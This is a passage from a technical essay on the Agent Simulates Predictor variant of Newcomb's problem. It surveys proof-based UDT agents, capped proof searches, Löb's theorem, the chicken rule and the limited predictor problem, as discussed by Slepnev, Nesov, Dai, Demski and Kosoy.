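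A small change to the model does show this. Suppose the agent and the predictor both use PA, with no extra axiom, and the predictor leaves the box empty unless it finds a proof that the agent one-boxes. The agent still two-boxes because PA is consistent, whether or not the predictor can prove that. PA is also sound, so the predictor finds no proof of one-boxing and leaves the box empty. The agent simulates the predictor, finds the box empty and gets $1,000. The predictor reaches by default the same answer that the extra axiom would let it prove.

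### When the predictor finds no proof

Slepnev's post did not specify a default for when the predictor finds no proof. One reader expected the predictor to always need one, because it can prove nothing about an agent that simulates it. That is wrong for Slepnev's agent, but the default can decide the outcome for other agents.

An agent that knows the prediction can always one-box, always two-box, do what the predictor predicted, or do the opposite. In a later discussion with Slepnev, a commenter drew these four rules as a game tree and pointed out that the problem does not determine the prediction for the last two. The table shows what each rule earns against two possible predictors. One leaves the box empty unless it proves that the agent one-boxes, and the other fills the box unless it proves that the agent two-boxes. Both use a sound formal system and a bound N large enough for the bounded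 version of Löb's theorem.

| Agent's rule | Box empty by default | Box full by default |
|---|---|---|
| Always one-box | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Always two-box | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Do what was predicted | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Do the opposite | $0 | $1,001,000 |

The third row follows from Löb's theorem. Suppose the box is empty by default. If there is a proof within the bound that the agent one-boxes, the predictor fills the box and the agent, which copies the prediction, one-boxes. The system can prove this conditional, so by the theorem it proves that the agent one-boxes. If the box is instead full by default, the same argument yields a proof that the agent two-boxes. Either prediction would be correct for this agent, so a predictor that looked for both kinds of proof and stopped at the first one it found could make either prediction, depending on the details of its search.

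The result in the last row assumes only that the predictors' proofs are sound. If either predictor proved what the contrary agent will do, the agent would do the opposite and the proof would be false. So neither predictor finds a proof, and both fall back on a default prediction, which is wrong. The commenter calculated that this rule beats always one-boxing only if the predictor facing it predicts one-boxing more than 1,000 times in 1,001.

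Slepnev suggested settling the matter as Drescher had in an earlier version of Newcomb's problem, where both boxes are transparent. In that version, the predictor simulates the agent seeing a full box, and fills the box if the simulated agent takes only that one. This gives the same payoffs as the column for an empty default, and the agent cannot create a paradox by doing the opposite of the prediction.

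Slepnev's agent belongs in the second row because it takes both boxes whatever it finds. It gets $1,000 from either predictor if the predictor has the consistency axiom. Without the axiom, the predictor that fills the box by default can't prove that the agent will two-box, so the agent gets $1,001,000. This default helps the agent only because it makes the predictor wrong, and Newcomb's problem assumes that the predictor is reliable.

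### Meeting a weak predictor many times

Vanessa Kosoy, who studies decision theory through agents that learn from experience, questioned whether ASP is a sensible test in its purely logical form. Kosoy joked about a predictor that is a one-line program returning "defect", with a code comment explaining that it defects only because it knows the other party will. The joke was half serious, because a predictor can be gradually weakened until it predicts nothing. Abram Demski, co-author of *Embedded Agency*, agreed that an agent should ignore a predictor that is weak enough.

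Kosoy argued that a learning agent needs no special remedy when the predictor also learns. Suppose the agent repeatedly meets the same weak predictor, which bases its forecasts on the agent's past choices. The agent has enough computing power to consider hypotheses that fully describe the predictor. It learns that one-boxing for long enough causes the predictor to fill the box, so it settles on one-boxing. If the predictor analyzes only the agent's source code and ignores its choices, the agent settles on two-boxing.

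Demski objected that the first result depends on how much the agent cares about the future. In the simplest case, the predictor expects the agent to repeat its last choice, and the agent values a dollar at the next meeting at d dollars now. If the box is full, two-boxing gains $1,000 now and costs $1,000,000 at the next meeting, so the agent one-boxes if d is more than 0.001 and two-boxes if it is less. An agent with d below 0.001 prefers to two-box at every meeting, yet it would also prefer to have been predictable as a one-boxer, and would commit to one-boxing in advance if it could.

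Kosoy replied that such an agent should two-box, because it prefers a small gain now to a large one later and is getting what it wants. It would make a commitment if it could make one that the predictor would see. Demski compared this behavior to hyperbolic discounting, a pattern of preferences in which people make plans they later want to abandon. He thought the agent had grounds for regret, since it could imagine the one-boxing strategy and see that one-boxing would have done better.

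To separate this regret from impatience, Demski supposed that the agent and the predictor both think for a while before they first meet. The predictor is a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it computes longer. It has the agent's source code and learns from similar cases that it works through by calculation, so its first forecast is probably right. An agent disposed to one-box would then find a full box at the first meeting, and $1,000,000 now is better than $1,000 now at any discount rate.

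Kosoy doubted that a predictor much weaker than the agent could predict it correctly at their first meeting, because the agent could compute the prediction and do the opposite. Demski answered that the agent could do so but had no reason to. Kosoy then asked how the agent would know that the predictor was accurate. If the agent had learned this from meeting many other predictors, it would also have learned that one-boxing leads to a full box.

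They also disagreed about the last meeting. Demski pointed out that an agent that learns to one-box for the sake of later rewards loses that reason when it expects no further meetings. If the agent knows which meeting is the last, the incentive can unravel backward through many earlier meetings. Kosoy was more interested in agents that care about a long future, since an agent that starts out ignorant needs time to learn.

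Demski was willing to drop the purely logical versions of ASP as a requirement and to use versions that involve learning as tests instead. This leaves Drescher's original case unsolved, because the agent there meets the predictor only once, and the predictor relies on general knowledge of the agent instead of the agent's track record.

### What a fair problem may depend on

No decision theory can do well on every problem, because someone can always devise a problem that punishes its users. A standard example is a predictor that rewards agents only if they choose the alphabetically first option because it comes first. Defenders of one-boxing usually say that Newcomb's problem is different because the payoff depends only on what the agent chooses, not on how it decides.

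In 2019 Chris Leong asked LessWrong readers whether ASP passes this test. Leong doubted it, since a weak predictor may be wrong about an agent whose algorithm is too complex for it. In Slepnev's model, the payoff depends on more than the agent's output. Two programs can both always return 1, one in a single line and the other after a calculation that the predictor cannot analyze. The predictor proves that the first program one-boxes, so it fills the box. For the second it uses its default, so if the default is an empty box, the program gets nothing.

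A reader of Slepnev's 2011 post had proposed ruling out such cases by defining the world program so that it receives only a strategy (a function from observations to decisions) and never the decision theory that produced it. ASP would then be ill-posed, because its predictor reasons about the decision theory. Nesov rejected this restriction. An agent's program determines how it fares in every situation, fair or unfair, and Nesov thought that only the agent's own preferences could make some of those situations irrelevant.

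jaek (2019), in *Thoughts from a Two Boxer*, called the location of the line between fair and unfair problems one of the biggest open questions in decision theory. In the same post, jaek doubted that a problem is fair if others in the environment have access to the agent's source code. That standard would exclude ASP, but also any version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor works by examining the agent's program.

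The answers to Leong were divided:

- **Dai** considered a problem fair if it captures part of a real one, and thought that ASP captures something about bargaining. Dai saw no reason to define a class of fair problems that excludes it, since it did not seem impossible to solve. If one theory did well on problems like ASP and another did well on the rest, an agent could identify the type of problem and use the appropriate theory. Leong suspected that doing well on ASP would mean doing badly elsewhere.
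- **Slepnev** had defined three essentially equivalent classes of fair problems for UDT, one of which consists of programs with a halting oracle. ASP fits none of them, and he agreed that it doesn't seem fair in spirit. But he had not found a satisfactory class for ordinary programs without oracles, so he regarded the question as open.
- **Taylor** thought ASP fair when it comes as one of a long sequence of similar problems, with a logical inductor as the predictor. The inductor can learn from earlier cases what the agent tends to do, whatever its source code looks like, so in the long run only the agent's policy matters.

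Taylor's version meets the test that payoffs depend only on what the agent does, but not until the predictor has had enough cases to learn from. In a single encounter, any predictor with limited computing power will treat some agents differently because of how they compute, even when those agents make the same choice.

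## Capping the agent's proof search below the predictor's

The simplest fix for the two-boxing agent is to lower its proof-length limit. Slepnev's agent loses because its limit is high enough for a proof that includes a transcript of the predictor's run. With a low enough limit, the agent can't derive the prediction, and the predictor, though weaker than the original agent, can retrace everything the agent does.

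Abram Demski described such an agent in a comment on *Predictable Exploration*, a post about agents that benefit from being predictable. The agent reasons in PA, and the predictor reasons in PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. The predictor searches only for a proof that the agent one-boxes. It fills the opaque box if it finds one and leaves the box empty otherwise. Demski measured both searches in computing time instead of proof length. The predictor has T<sub>1</sub> steps. The agent could run for T<sub>2</sub> steps, far more than T<sub>1</sub>, but it stops after T<sub>0</sub>, far fewer than T<sub>1</sub>.

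### A worked example

Let T<sub>0</sub> be a million steps, T<sub>1</sub> a billion and T<sub>2</sub> a quadrillion. Suppose a proof by simulation needs 100 characters for each step it records. Suppose also that both parties try promising proofs first instead of going through every string, and that the predictor begins with the transcript of the agent's run.

The capped agent can prove what one-boxing pays without running anything:

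1. **A() stops within a million steps.** The limit is written in its source code.
2. **If A() returns 1, a proof of at most 100 million characters shows that it does.** This is the transcript of the agent's run. PA can prove in general that every program that halts has such a transcript, and how long it is.
3. **The predictor finds that proof.** It tries the transcript first, and 100 million characters take up about a tenth of its billion steps.
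4. **The predictor fills the box, so U()=1,000,000.**

Together these lines prove "if A()=1 then U()=1,000,000". The proof is short because it refers to the million steps, the billion steps and the transcript without writing them out. Suppose the agent finds it after 200,000 steps.

The agent searches for the full million steps, so it would switch to two-boxing if it found a proof that this pays more. The only higher payoff is $1,001,000, for taking both boxes when the opaque one is full. If the agent found a proof that two-boxing yields this, it would take both boxes, and the opaque box would be full because PA is sound. But the predictor fills the box only if it proves that the agent one-boxes, and PA with the consistency axiom is also sound, so the agent would have to one-box. This is a contradiction, so the agent never finds a proof of $1,001,000. It returns 1, the predictor writes out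 the transcript and fills the box, and the agent gets $1,000,000.

The agent doesn't have to trust the predictor's axioms for this. Demski pointed out that the agent may be unable to tell whether PA plus the consistency axiom is sound, but it only has to make sure that there is a proof for the predictor to find. The predictor doesn't need the consistency axiom here, since a transcript is already a proof in PA. In Slepnev's model, the predictor needed the axiom to reason about a search it could not carry out.

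If the same agent used its full quadrillion steps, it would lose. It could easily write out a transcript of the predictor's billion-step run, which has 100 billion characters, and would then take both boxes for $1,000, as in Slepnev's model.

The assumptions behind these numbers are generous. If the agent tried every string over an alphabet of 50 symbols, it could not finish the four-character strings in a million steps. If the searches are blind, the predictor's limit has to be exponential in the length of the agent's transcript, so "far below" has to mean exponentially below. The figure of 100 characters per step is also optimistic. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* estimates that a transcript recording the whole memory at each step grows as the square of the running time. The transcript of a million-step run could then take a trillion characters, which is more than the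 predictor can examine, and the cap would have to come down to about 30,000 steps. The transcript of the predictor's run could also grow to as much as 10<sup>18</sup> characters, which would no longer fit within a quadrillion steps. The argument still holds, but the three limits would have to be further apart.

### Two conditions on the cap

The cap has to be high enough for the agent to find the payoff proof, which takes 200,000 steps in the example. An agent that stops after 10,000 steps finds no payoff proofs and takes its program's default action. LaVictoire's agents two-box by default. The predictor can retrace such a short run and predict the two-boxing, so an agent with that default gets $1,000.

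The cap must also be low enough for the predictor to retrace the agent's run. At 100 characters per step, a billion-step predictor can handle a run of just under ten million steps. Suppose the cap is 100 million. The transcript can then reach ten billion characters, so line 3 of the agent's proof fails. The agent still can't simulate the predictor, since that would take 100 billion characters. Unless it has a cleverer proof, it knows neither what is in the box nor how its choice affects the contents, and it falls back on its default.

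In the example, any cap between 200,000 and just under ten million steps lets the agent earn the million dollars. The lower limit depends on how hard the problem is to analyze, and the upper limit on how much the predictor can compute. If the predictor is weak enough, the upper limit falls below the lower one and no cap works. For example, a predictor with ten million steps can retrace a run of at most 100,000, which is too short for the agent to find its payoff proof. An agent that always one-boxes would still get the million from this predictor, because that agent runs for only a few steps.

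### Why the agent has to know that it will stop early

An agent that just happens to stop early may still lose. Suppose the agent's code sets a limit of a quadrillion steps, but the agent one-boxes as soon as it finds a proof that this pays $1,000,000. If it found the proof from the worked example, it would stop after 200,000 steps, and the predictor could easily retrace the run.

But the agent needs a bound on its own running time to prove line 1, and the only bound it can get from its source code is a quadrillion steps. A transcript of that length would have 10<sup>17</sup> characters, a hundred million times the number of steps the predictor has. The agent can't show that the predictor will find the transcript, so it doesn't find the payoff proof. It keeps searching until it has simulated the predictor, and then it takes both boxes. This is the difficulty behind Slepnev's remark that the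 agent does not "know" it will use only a small part of its computing power. Capping the proof search in the source code removes this difficulty. An agent could also reason explicitly about its running time, but that would require a different program.

The 2010 thread on ASP began with a simpler form of this suggestion, when a commenter called ata asked why an agent that expects to lose by predicting the predictor can't choose not to predict it and decide in the usual way instead. Slepnev answered that the existing formal versions of UDT "have no concept of 'stop thinking'". A proof-based agent evaluates its actions, and ending the search is not one of them. He added that the challenge was to find a general theory that handles ASP automatically, not to solve this one problem.

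In the discussion of Slepnev's 2011 model, one reply pointed out that the harm comes from using the long proof, not from generating it. The agent could therefore keep computing after a million steps if nothing it found could change its choice. The predictor would then need a short proof that the later steps don't affect the result, which is easy if the program stores its choice and never alters it.

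### Nesov's proposal to decide early

In March 2012 Nesov reached a similar idea by extending the chicken rule, which stops an agent from proving what it will do before it decides. Nesov wanted also to keep the agent from proving what the predictor will do.

According to Nesov, an agent needs several possible outcomes to compare, just as it needs several possible actions. Once the agent in ASP has simulated the predictor, it has only one prediction left to consider. The weak predictor can't make itself unpredictable to the agent, so the agent has to avoid predicting it.

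Nesov's predictor, like Demski's, tries to prove that the agent one-boxes and otherwise predicts two-boxing. The agent runs its own proof search for a set number of steps, and if it finds a proof that the predictor will predict one-boxing, it takes both boxes. Doing so would make the prediction false, which can't happen if both formal systems are sound, so the agent never finds such a proof and, as with the chicken rule, never has to carry out the threat. Nesov hoped this would leave the agent simple enough for the predictor to analyze.

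Slepnev asked whether the predictor wouldn't then predict two-boxing, since the agent two-boxes whenever it foresees a prediction of one-boxing. Nesov replied that the agent is not supposed to foresee the prediction. It should be unable to prove, in the steps allowed, that the predictor predicts one-boxing, but able to prove that the predictor does so if the agent one-boxes. The agent needs only this conditional statement to choose well.

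Wei Dai did not understand this answer and reported that Slepnev didn't either. Dai argued that if the predictor outputs "one-box", then simulating it gives a proof of that output, with a length proportional to the predictor's running time. An agent that goes through all proofs up to a large enough length must find this proof. Dai could not see how the rule would prevent that, unless the rule made the predictor output something else.

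Nesov answered that the agent doesn't search for long enough to simulate the predictor. It decides early, because it soon finds a proof that the predictor will predict one-boxing if the agent one-boxes. This may also be why the predictor can work out the agent's choice with its limited resources. The rule applies for very few steps compared with the number the agent could compute.

Dai's objection is correct for an agent that uses all its computing power, and Nesov's reply avoids it by capping the agent's proof search. The reply succeeds mostly because of the cap, and Nesov's extra rule may be unnecessary. In the worked example, an agent that proved the box was full could go on to prove that two-boxing yields $1,001,000, and would therefore take both boxes. So an agent that picks the highest proven payoff already behaves as Nesov's rule requires.

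Dai also asked how the agent could tell which things around it to treat as opponents and avoid predicting. He thought this could make the approach unworkable and was surprised that Nesov had not listed it as an open problem. Nesov replied that the post collected several uses of one trick and did not propose a complete decision algorithm. He suggested that perhaps the agent should make all sorts of facts unpredictable in this way, as long as they stay predictable given its own choice. He added that this might be what it means to gain control over an event, and that an agent would want to control as many events as possible.

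Nobody proved that the proposal works. The first open problem Nesov listed was to formalize the analysis of ASP and prove that the agent one-boxes and the predictor expects it to. In another thread, a participant who had just read the proposal did not know how to formalize deciding quickly in general, but thought the idea might someday give a nice solution. Demski supplies the missing argument for a capped agent in one case, where the cap is fixed in advance and the predictor's limit is known.

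### What a fixed cap costs

In the ordinary Newcomb problem, any sufficiently high limit on the proof search gives the same result. In ASP, the limit has to fall within a range that depends on the predictor, and the agent doesn't work out this range before it starts. The programmer therefore has to know roughly how much the predictor can compute and set the limit accordingly. A limit of a million steps works against a predictor with a billion steps, but fails against one with 50 million, which can retrace a run of only 500,000 steps.

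A cap that suits the predictor can also be wrong for other problems. Take a world without a predictor, in which action 1 always pays $1,000 and the payoff of action 2 depends on a long calculation f():

```
def U():
    if A() == 1:
        return 1000
    return 1000000 if f() == 0 else 0
```

Suppose f() runs for ten million steps and returns 0, and there is no quicker way to learn this than to run it. Action 2 is then worth $1,000,000, but proving this takes a transcript of a billion characters. An agent with a cap of a million steps soon proves that action 1 yields $1,000. It never finds the proof about action 2, so it takes action 1. With its full quadrillion steps, it would find both proofs and take action 2. The cap costs the agent $999,000, the same amount the agent gained from the cap in ASP.

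The table shows what four caps earn in the two problems, if the agent two-boxes in ASP when it finds no payoff proofs.

| Cap on the agent's search | Payoff in ASP | Payoff in the second problem |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 steps | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 1 million steps | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| 100 million steps | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 1 quadrillion steps | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |

No single cap earns the agent the million in both problems. ASP requires a cap below ten million steps, while the second problem requires a cap of at least a billion. With a cap in between, such as 100 million steps, the predictor cannot retrace the agent's search, and the agent cannot be relied on to finish the calculation.

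A programmer who knew that the agent would face ASP could choose the right cap, but could also write a program that always returns 1, which earns as much and needs no proofs. The capped agent improves on this program only if the same cap also works for other problems. It does for ordinary Newcomb's problem, and for any problem with short payoff proofs. Demski saw no way for a proof-based agent to get the million in ASP and still think longer when that would help.

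The same trade-off appears in agents that use a logical inductor instead of a proof search. *Predictable Exploration* considers basing decisions on the inductor's early beliefs, and notes that running it for less time makes the agent more predictable but less intelligent. Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, reduces this loss of intelligence by using the inductor's early beliefs to choose a policy, a rule for acting on what the inductor will believe after running much longer. The agent still uses its long computation, but only in the way its early beliefs recommended.

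Someone still has to decide when the policy is chosen. The inductor's beliefs must be sensible by then, but it must not yet have worked out the predictor's verdict. Choosing earlier covers more problems, including those with weaker predictors, but it relies on cruder beliefs, so the agent takes longer to arrive at reasonable policies. Demski called the method a "dirty trick" because it gives no guidance on when to choose. One reader proposed letting an even earlier stage choose the time. Another replied that extra stages give more protection against learning too much, but leave the first choice to an even less informed inductor.

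An agent that meets the predictor repeatedly can learn how much to compute. In the discussion with Demski about learning agents, Kosoy sketched a version in which the predictor sees the agent's state at the start of each round and tries to simulate it. The simulation succeeds if the agent runs no programs that need more computation than the predictor can do, and otherwise the predictor may assume the worst. The agent can then learn that the predictor cooperates whenever the agent avoids such programs and cooperates itself. It could also learn exactly how the predictor's output depends on the agent's state, but that alone guarantees only the payoff for mutual defection, so it doesn't change what the agent does. The agent doesn't have to be told the predictor's limit, but it needs many rounds to discover it, and Drescher's problem has only one.

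## Letting the agent take its own running time into account

A programmer who caps the agent's search has to know beforehand how much the predictor can compute. In the comments on Slepnev's 2011 post on ASP, readers discussed whether the agent could work out how long to search. One asked what would happen if the agent proved that using any proof longer than N characters yields only $1,000. A related suggestion was to let a proof use its own length as a premise, so that the payoff from acting on it would depend on its length. The agent and the predictor could then both prove that acting on a long proof yields $1,000 or nothing, and the agent would choose a shorter proof that yields $1,000,000. The person who suggested this did not know whether it was correct.

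Slepnev replied that he would like a decision theory that did such things automatically when the situation called for it, but his formal version didn't. His agent ranks payoff proofs only by payoff. It might prove that long proofs lead to $1,000, but nothing in its program would make it discard a payoff proof for being too long.

A proof can mention its own length without paradox. One can write the number 1,000 wherever the length should appear, then pad the proof with irrelevant lines until it has exactly 1,000 characters. Making the agent use this information is harder. Slepnev achieved this in March 2012 for a simpler problem, and gave Wei Dai much of the credit.

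### The limited predictor problem

In the limited predictor problem, the predictor doesn't search for proofs. It runs the agent's program for N steps and predicts whatever the program returns. If the program hasn't finished by then, it predicts two-boxing:

```
def P():
    result = run(A, N)    # "unfinished" if A() needs more than N steps
    return 1 if result == 1 else 2
```

The world program is the same as in ASP. The agent's payoff now depends on what it returns and how long it takes:

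| Agent's choice | Finishes within N steps | Takes longer |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxes | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-boxes | $1,000 | $1,000 |

After N steps, the opaque box is certain to be empty, so an agent that is still running does best by taking both boxes.

A program that always returns 1 wins for all but the tiniest N, so the challenge is to write an agent that receives the source code of a world, works out what to do, and would also do well in other worlds. Any agent that has to read the problem first will fail if N is very small, so Slepnev allowed a lower bound on N that leaves enough time for this. He initially thought he could write an agent that succeeded for every N above a certain bound. A reader tried to write a program as a counterexample to one of his claims, but got stuck on defining what a solution would be.

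### With a halting oracle, the agent finishes in time

The agent from *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* solves the problem if N is high enough. It applies the chicken rule, asks the oracle which payoff its formal system proves for each action, and returns the action with the higher payoff. The oracle answers each question in one step, however long the proof is. An agent that checks only the four possible payoffs ($0, $1,000, $1,000,000 and $1,001,000) needs two questions for the chicken rule and at most eight for the payoffs. If the whole run takes about a thousand steps, the agent's formal system can easily prove a bound on the running time from the source code.

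The predictor must be able to run the agent's code, including its oracle calls. Suppose N is a million. The formal system proves that the predictor's run of the agent finishes, and therefore that P() and A() return the same value. The problem is then the same as ordinary Newcomb's problem, so the agent one-boxes.

In ASP, an agent that could examine proofs of any length would prove the predictor's verdict and take both boxes. Here the chicken rule prevents that. Because P() and A() provably agree, a proof that P()=1 would also give a proof that A() is not 2, which the rule excludes if the system is sound. In ASP, a proof of the verdict doesn't rule out either action, so the chicken rule doesn't block it.

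### A random limit defeats exhaustive search

Without an oracle, an agent has to search for proofs itself, which takes time. Slepnev showed that for most values of N, no agent that goes through all proofs in order of length can finish before the predictor gives up.

Suppose N is a number with 1,000 binary digits, where the first is 1 and the rest are chosen by coin flips. N is roughly 10<sup>301</sup>, far more than the number of steps any physical computer could run.

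1. **The predictor's source code contains N.** This takes about 1,000 bits, because a random number almost never has a much shorter description.
2. **A proof about U() is longer than 1,000 bits.** It has to state which program it is about, and that program includes the predictor.
3. **The agent must first go through all the shorter strings.** There are 2<sup>1001</sup> − 2 strings of between 1 and 1,000 bits, which is at least twice N.
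4. **The predictor runs out of steps first.** The agent spends at least one step on each string, so it is still searching after N steps. The predictor assumes two-boxing and leaves the box empty.

A larger random N doesn't help, because each extra binary digit doubles both the predictor's time and the number of strings the agent has to examine. The proof must also include the rest of the world program and the reasoning itself. If N has 1,000 bits and these add another 1,000, the search takes about N<sup>2</sup> steps.

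Some large numbers, such as 2<sup>1000</sup>, have short descriptions, but such numbers are rare. There are 2<sup>999</sup> numbers with exactly 1,000 binary digits, and fewer than 2<sup>980</sup> descriptions shorter than 980 bits. So fewer than one in 500,000 of these numbers can be described in under 980 bits.

The obstacle depends on the agent searching exhaustively. The agent has the source code of U(), so it can read N there. If it built its proofs around a copy of that code, it would not have to find the 1,000 bits by trial and error. It would still have to find the rest of the proof quickly. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, 10<sup>301</sup> steps are enough to try every string of up to about 175 characters.

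### A proof that assumes a short run

A reader questioned the claim that the predictor's source code must be as long as N, and offered the example of `3^^^3`, which a proof can write in five characters. In this notation, `3^^3` is 3<sup>27</sup>, or 7,625,597,484,987, and `3^^^3` is a tower of exponents containing that many threes.

Slepnev had an agent for limits of this kind, which are huge but have short definitions. It extends the agent from *A model of UDT without proof limits* by adding a condition on running time to each proof. Let g(L) be an upper bound on the agent's running time if its first step ends with proofs of at most L characters. One way to write the agent is:

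1. For L = 1, 2, 3 and so on, search the proofs of up to L characters for statements of the form "if A()=a and runtime(A)<g(L), then U()=u". Go to step 2 as soon as there is one for each action.
2. Search the proofs of up to 10<sup>L</sup> characters for a statement of the form "if runtime(A)<g(L), then A()≠a". If there is one, return a.
3. Otherwise, return the action with the largest u.

The program contains a formula for g, a bound on its own running time. The programmer can calculate this bound without running anything, by multiplying the number of strings in each search by the longest time needed to check one and adding a generous margin.

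A capped agent can prove that it will stop early, but only because its source code contains the cap. Slepnev's agent takes both an early stop and "A()=1" as premises. If it then returns 1 within g(L) steps, both premises are true.

For example, let N be 10<sup>10<sup>10,000</sup></sup>, which a program can define in 14 characters as `10^(10^(10^4))`. Suppose the payoff proofs fit within 1,000 characters, so L is 1,000.

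- **One-boxing.** Assume that A()=1 and that the agent runs for less than g(1,000) steps. Since g(1,000) is less than N, the predictor's run of the agent finishes and returns 1. The box is full and U()=1,000,000.
- **Two-boxing.** If A()=2, the predictor predicts two-boxing whether or not its run finishes, so U()=1,000. This proof doesn't need the condition on running time.

The first proof depends on g(1,000) being less than N. Step 1 examines only about 10<sup>1,700</sup> strings, but step 2 covers every string of up to 10<sup>1,000</sup> characters. With 50 symbols, the number of these strings is 10 to the power of about 1.7 × 10<sup>1,000</sup>. Even with the time needed to check each string, g(1,000) is below 10<sup>10<sup>1,001</sup></sup>, which is far below N. The proof can show this by comparing exponents, without writing out either number.

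Because its formal system is sound, the agent finds nothing in step 2 and returns 1 in step 3. It finishes with time to spare, the predictor fills the box, and the agent gets $1,000,000.

More generally, the agent succeeds whenever N is greater than g(L), where L is the length of the intended proofs. Some numbers with short definitions are too small. For example, 10<sup>10,000</sup> is far smaller than g(1,000), and even 10<sup>10<sup>1,000</sup></sup> is too small because step 2 has to examine more strings than that. Slepnev therefore said that N must be defined with triple exponentials or something more compact. If N is too small, the agent is still searching when the predictor gives up. The agent eventually proves that the box is empty, if necessary by writing out the predictor's run, and takes both boxes for $1,000.

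Almost all of the agent's running time goes into the guard against spurious proofs in step 2. Without this guard, the agent could succeed against much smaller limits but might act on a spurious proof.

### Is the condition on running time necessary?

One reader doubted that the explicit condition made any difference, because any proof of "if A()=a then U()=u" would have to deal with the running time, making the bound implicit. Slepnev answered that the agent might not find such a proof, since the problem makes the version with the running time easier to prove. He conceded that the reader might be right and called the matter "a little tricky".

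The reader then argued that the two versions are nearly interchangeable. If the agent has proved the version with the condition, it is about to stop, so the condition is true and can be dropped. Slepnev asked for a short proof of this. The reader tried to construct one from the facts that the agent's running time is bounded by a function of its longest proof, and that any statement it has proved has a proof no longer than that. The reader then noticed that the argument requires the agent to prove "the agent proves X", which it may be unable to do even when it can easily prove X.

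Löb's theorem appears to close this gap. Take an agent without the running-time conditions, and let X be "if A()=1 then U()=1,000,000".

1. Suppose X has a proof of at most L characters, where g(L) is less than N. The payoff of two-boxing also has a short proof, so the agent's first step ends by length L.
2. The agent then finishes within g(L) steps, so the predictor's run finishes too, and X is true.
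3. The formal system can follow this reasoning from the source code. It therefore proves "if X has a proof of at most L characters, then X is true".
4. By the bounded version of Löb's theorem, the system proves X itself if L is large enough.

So the reader's first guess was probably right when N is large enough. Slepnev's condition makes the proof more direct, because the agent can assume that it will stop early instead of using Löb's theorem to prove it.

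### Problems in which finishing sooner never hurts

Slepnev drew a more general lesson from this agent. UDT and timeless decision theory were designed for problems in which only the agent's decision affects the payoff, but a program can also control other facts about itself. It can work out how the payoff depends on both its return value and its running time, choose the best combination, and return that value after running for that long.

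He described this as a natural extension of quining, the technique that lets a program refer to its own source code. The programmer writes a program that correctly judges how long it has run so far. Slepnev thought the same idea could cover memory use and other properties. A sufficiently ingenious programmer could write a program that sometimes decides to waste time, or to run for an even number of clock cycles.

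His agent for the limited predictor problem doesn't need to do any of this, because the problem belongs to a simpler class. In this class, the payoff depends only on the return value and the running time, and returning the same value sooner never hurts. The agent therefore never has a reason to wait, and in the limited predictor problem it needs only an upper bound on its running time.

Other problems fall outside the class. A world might pay $1,000,000 only to an agent that one-boxes after at least a million steps, and an agent might finish too soon. Another world might pay only if the number of steps is even. Knowing that the running time is below g(L) doesn't help with either.

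The class includes ordinary Newcomb's problem and every other problem in which only the decision matters, because finishing sooner makes no difference. Slepnev's agent also does well on the usual problems of this kind. It has no fixed cap, so it can handle the ten-million-step calculation that was too long for the million-step cap. It searches until it has a proof about each action, even if one of the proofs has a billion characters, and then takes the action that pays $1,000,000.

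The agent may still fail on a problem in the class. Suppose the world pays as in ordinary Newcomb's problem but deducts $1 for every million steps. Finishing sooner is always at least as good, so the problem is in the class. But the agent looks for a proof of an exact payoff, and the upper bound g(L) on its running time doesn't determine one. The bound is so large that it doesn't even give a useful estimate of the payoff.

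### When the predictor searches for proofs instead

ASP is outside this class, because its predictor analyzes the agent instead of running it. Two programs that both return 1 after the same number of steps get the same payoff in the limited predictor problem, but they may get different payoffs in ASP, because the predictor may be able to analyze only one of them. ASP's payoff therefore depends on more than output and running time.

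A commenter on *A model of UDT without proof limits* asked whether the chicken rule ruins any attempt to solve ASP with short proofs about the agent's action. If the predictor can find a short proof that A()=1, so can the agent. The agent has then also proved that A() is not 2, so the rule makes it return 2. Slepnev answered that the predictor in his version of ASP has stronger axioms, so a statement may have a short proof in the predictor's system but only a long one in the agent's.

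A predictor that simulates the agent avoids this conflict because it learns the agent's choice from a run far longer than any proof the agent checks. With L at 1,000, step 2 covers proofs of up to 10<sup>1,000</sup> characters, while a transcript of the agent's run has more than 10<sup>10<sup>1,000</sup></sup> characters. A proof-searching predictor that could examine such transcripts would also avoid the conflict. One with a smaller proof-length limit would need to prove something that the agent's system can't prove, or can prove only with a longer proof.

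The agent faces a further problem even if the predictor can examine such transcripts. Suppose the predictor fills the box if and only if it finds a proof that the agent one-boxes. The agent can still prove that one-boxing pays $1,000,000, assuming it stops early, because a transcript of its run would then be short enough for the predictor. To prove that two-boxing pays $1,000, the agent must rule out that the predictor's system proves "A()=1" even though A() returns 2. This requires the consistency of that system, as the same commenter noticed in a slightly different form. In the limited predictor problem, the corresponding step is trivial, because a run of A() cannot return 1 if A() returns 2.

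Step 1 doesn't end until the agent has a proof for each action, so the agent keeps searching because it has no proof about two-boxing. L keeps growing until g(L) exceeds anything the predictor could check, and the proof for one-boxing no longer works. The agent eventually simulates the predictor and takes both boxes. Demski's capped agent avoids this because it stops at a fixed time and compares the payoffs it has proved by then.

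Slepnev told the commenter that his earlier post on ASP already contained a rigorous proof that this kind of agent fails. He wondered whether an algorithm that searched for proofs of some other form might succeed.

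## Changing the order in which proofs are searched

An agent that searches for proofs may try short proofs first, try proofs of large payoffs first, or look for proofs of only one outcome. Because the agent acts on the proofs it finds, changing the search order can change its choice even when the same proofs are available. People working on UDT changed the order mainly to avoid spurious proofs, but some orders also change the outcome in ASP.

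### Shortest proofs first, with a guard

Nesov's finite version of the chicken rule covers proofs of up to slightly more than 2L characters, where L is a length calculated in advance to be enough for the intended payoff proofs. A commenter on Nesov's post pointed out a possible circularity. The rule's length limit is a number in the agent's source code, so raising it can lengthen proofs about the agent, which then requires a larger L. Nesov agreed that this could happen. The programmer therefore has to choose an L that is still large enough once the limit is in the code. This is easy in Newcomb's problem, because the payoff proofs don't depend on the agent's code.

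Slepnev's 2012 agent goes through proofs in order of length until it has a payoff proof for each action. If the longest of these has L characters, the agent then applies the chicken rule to proofs of up to 10<sup>L</sup> characters. Nobody has to know L beforehand, because the agent sets this guard only after it has found the payoff proofs. It works like Slepnev's agent for the limited predictor problem, but without the conditions on running time.

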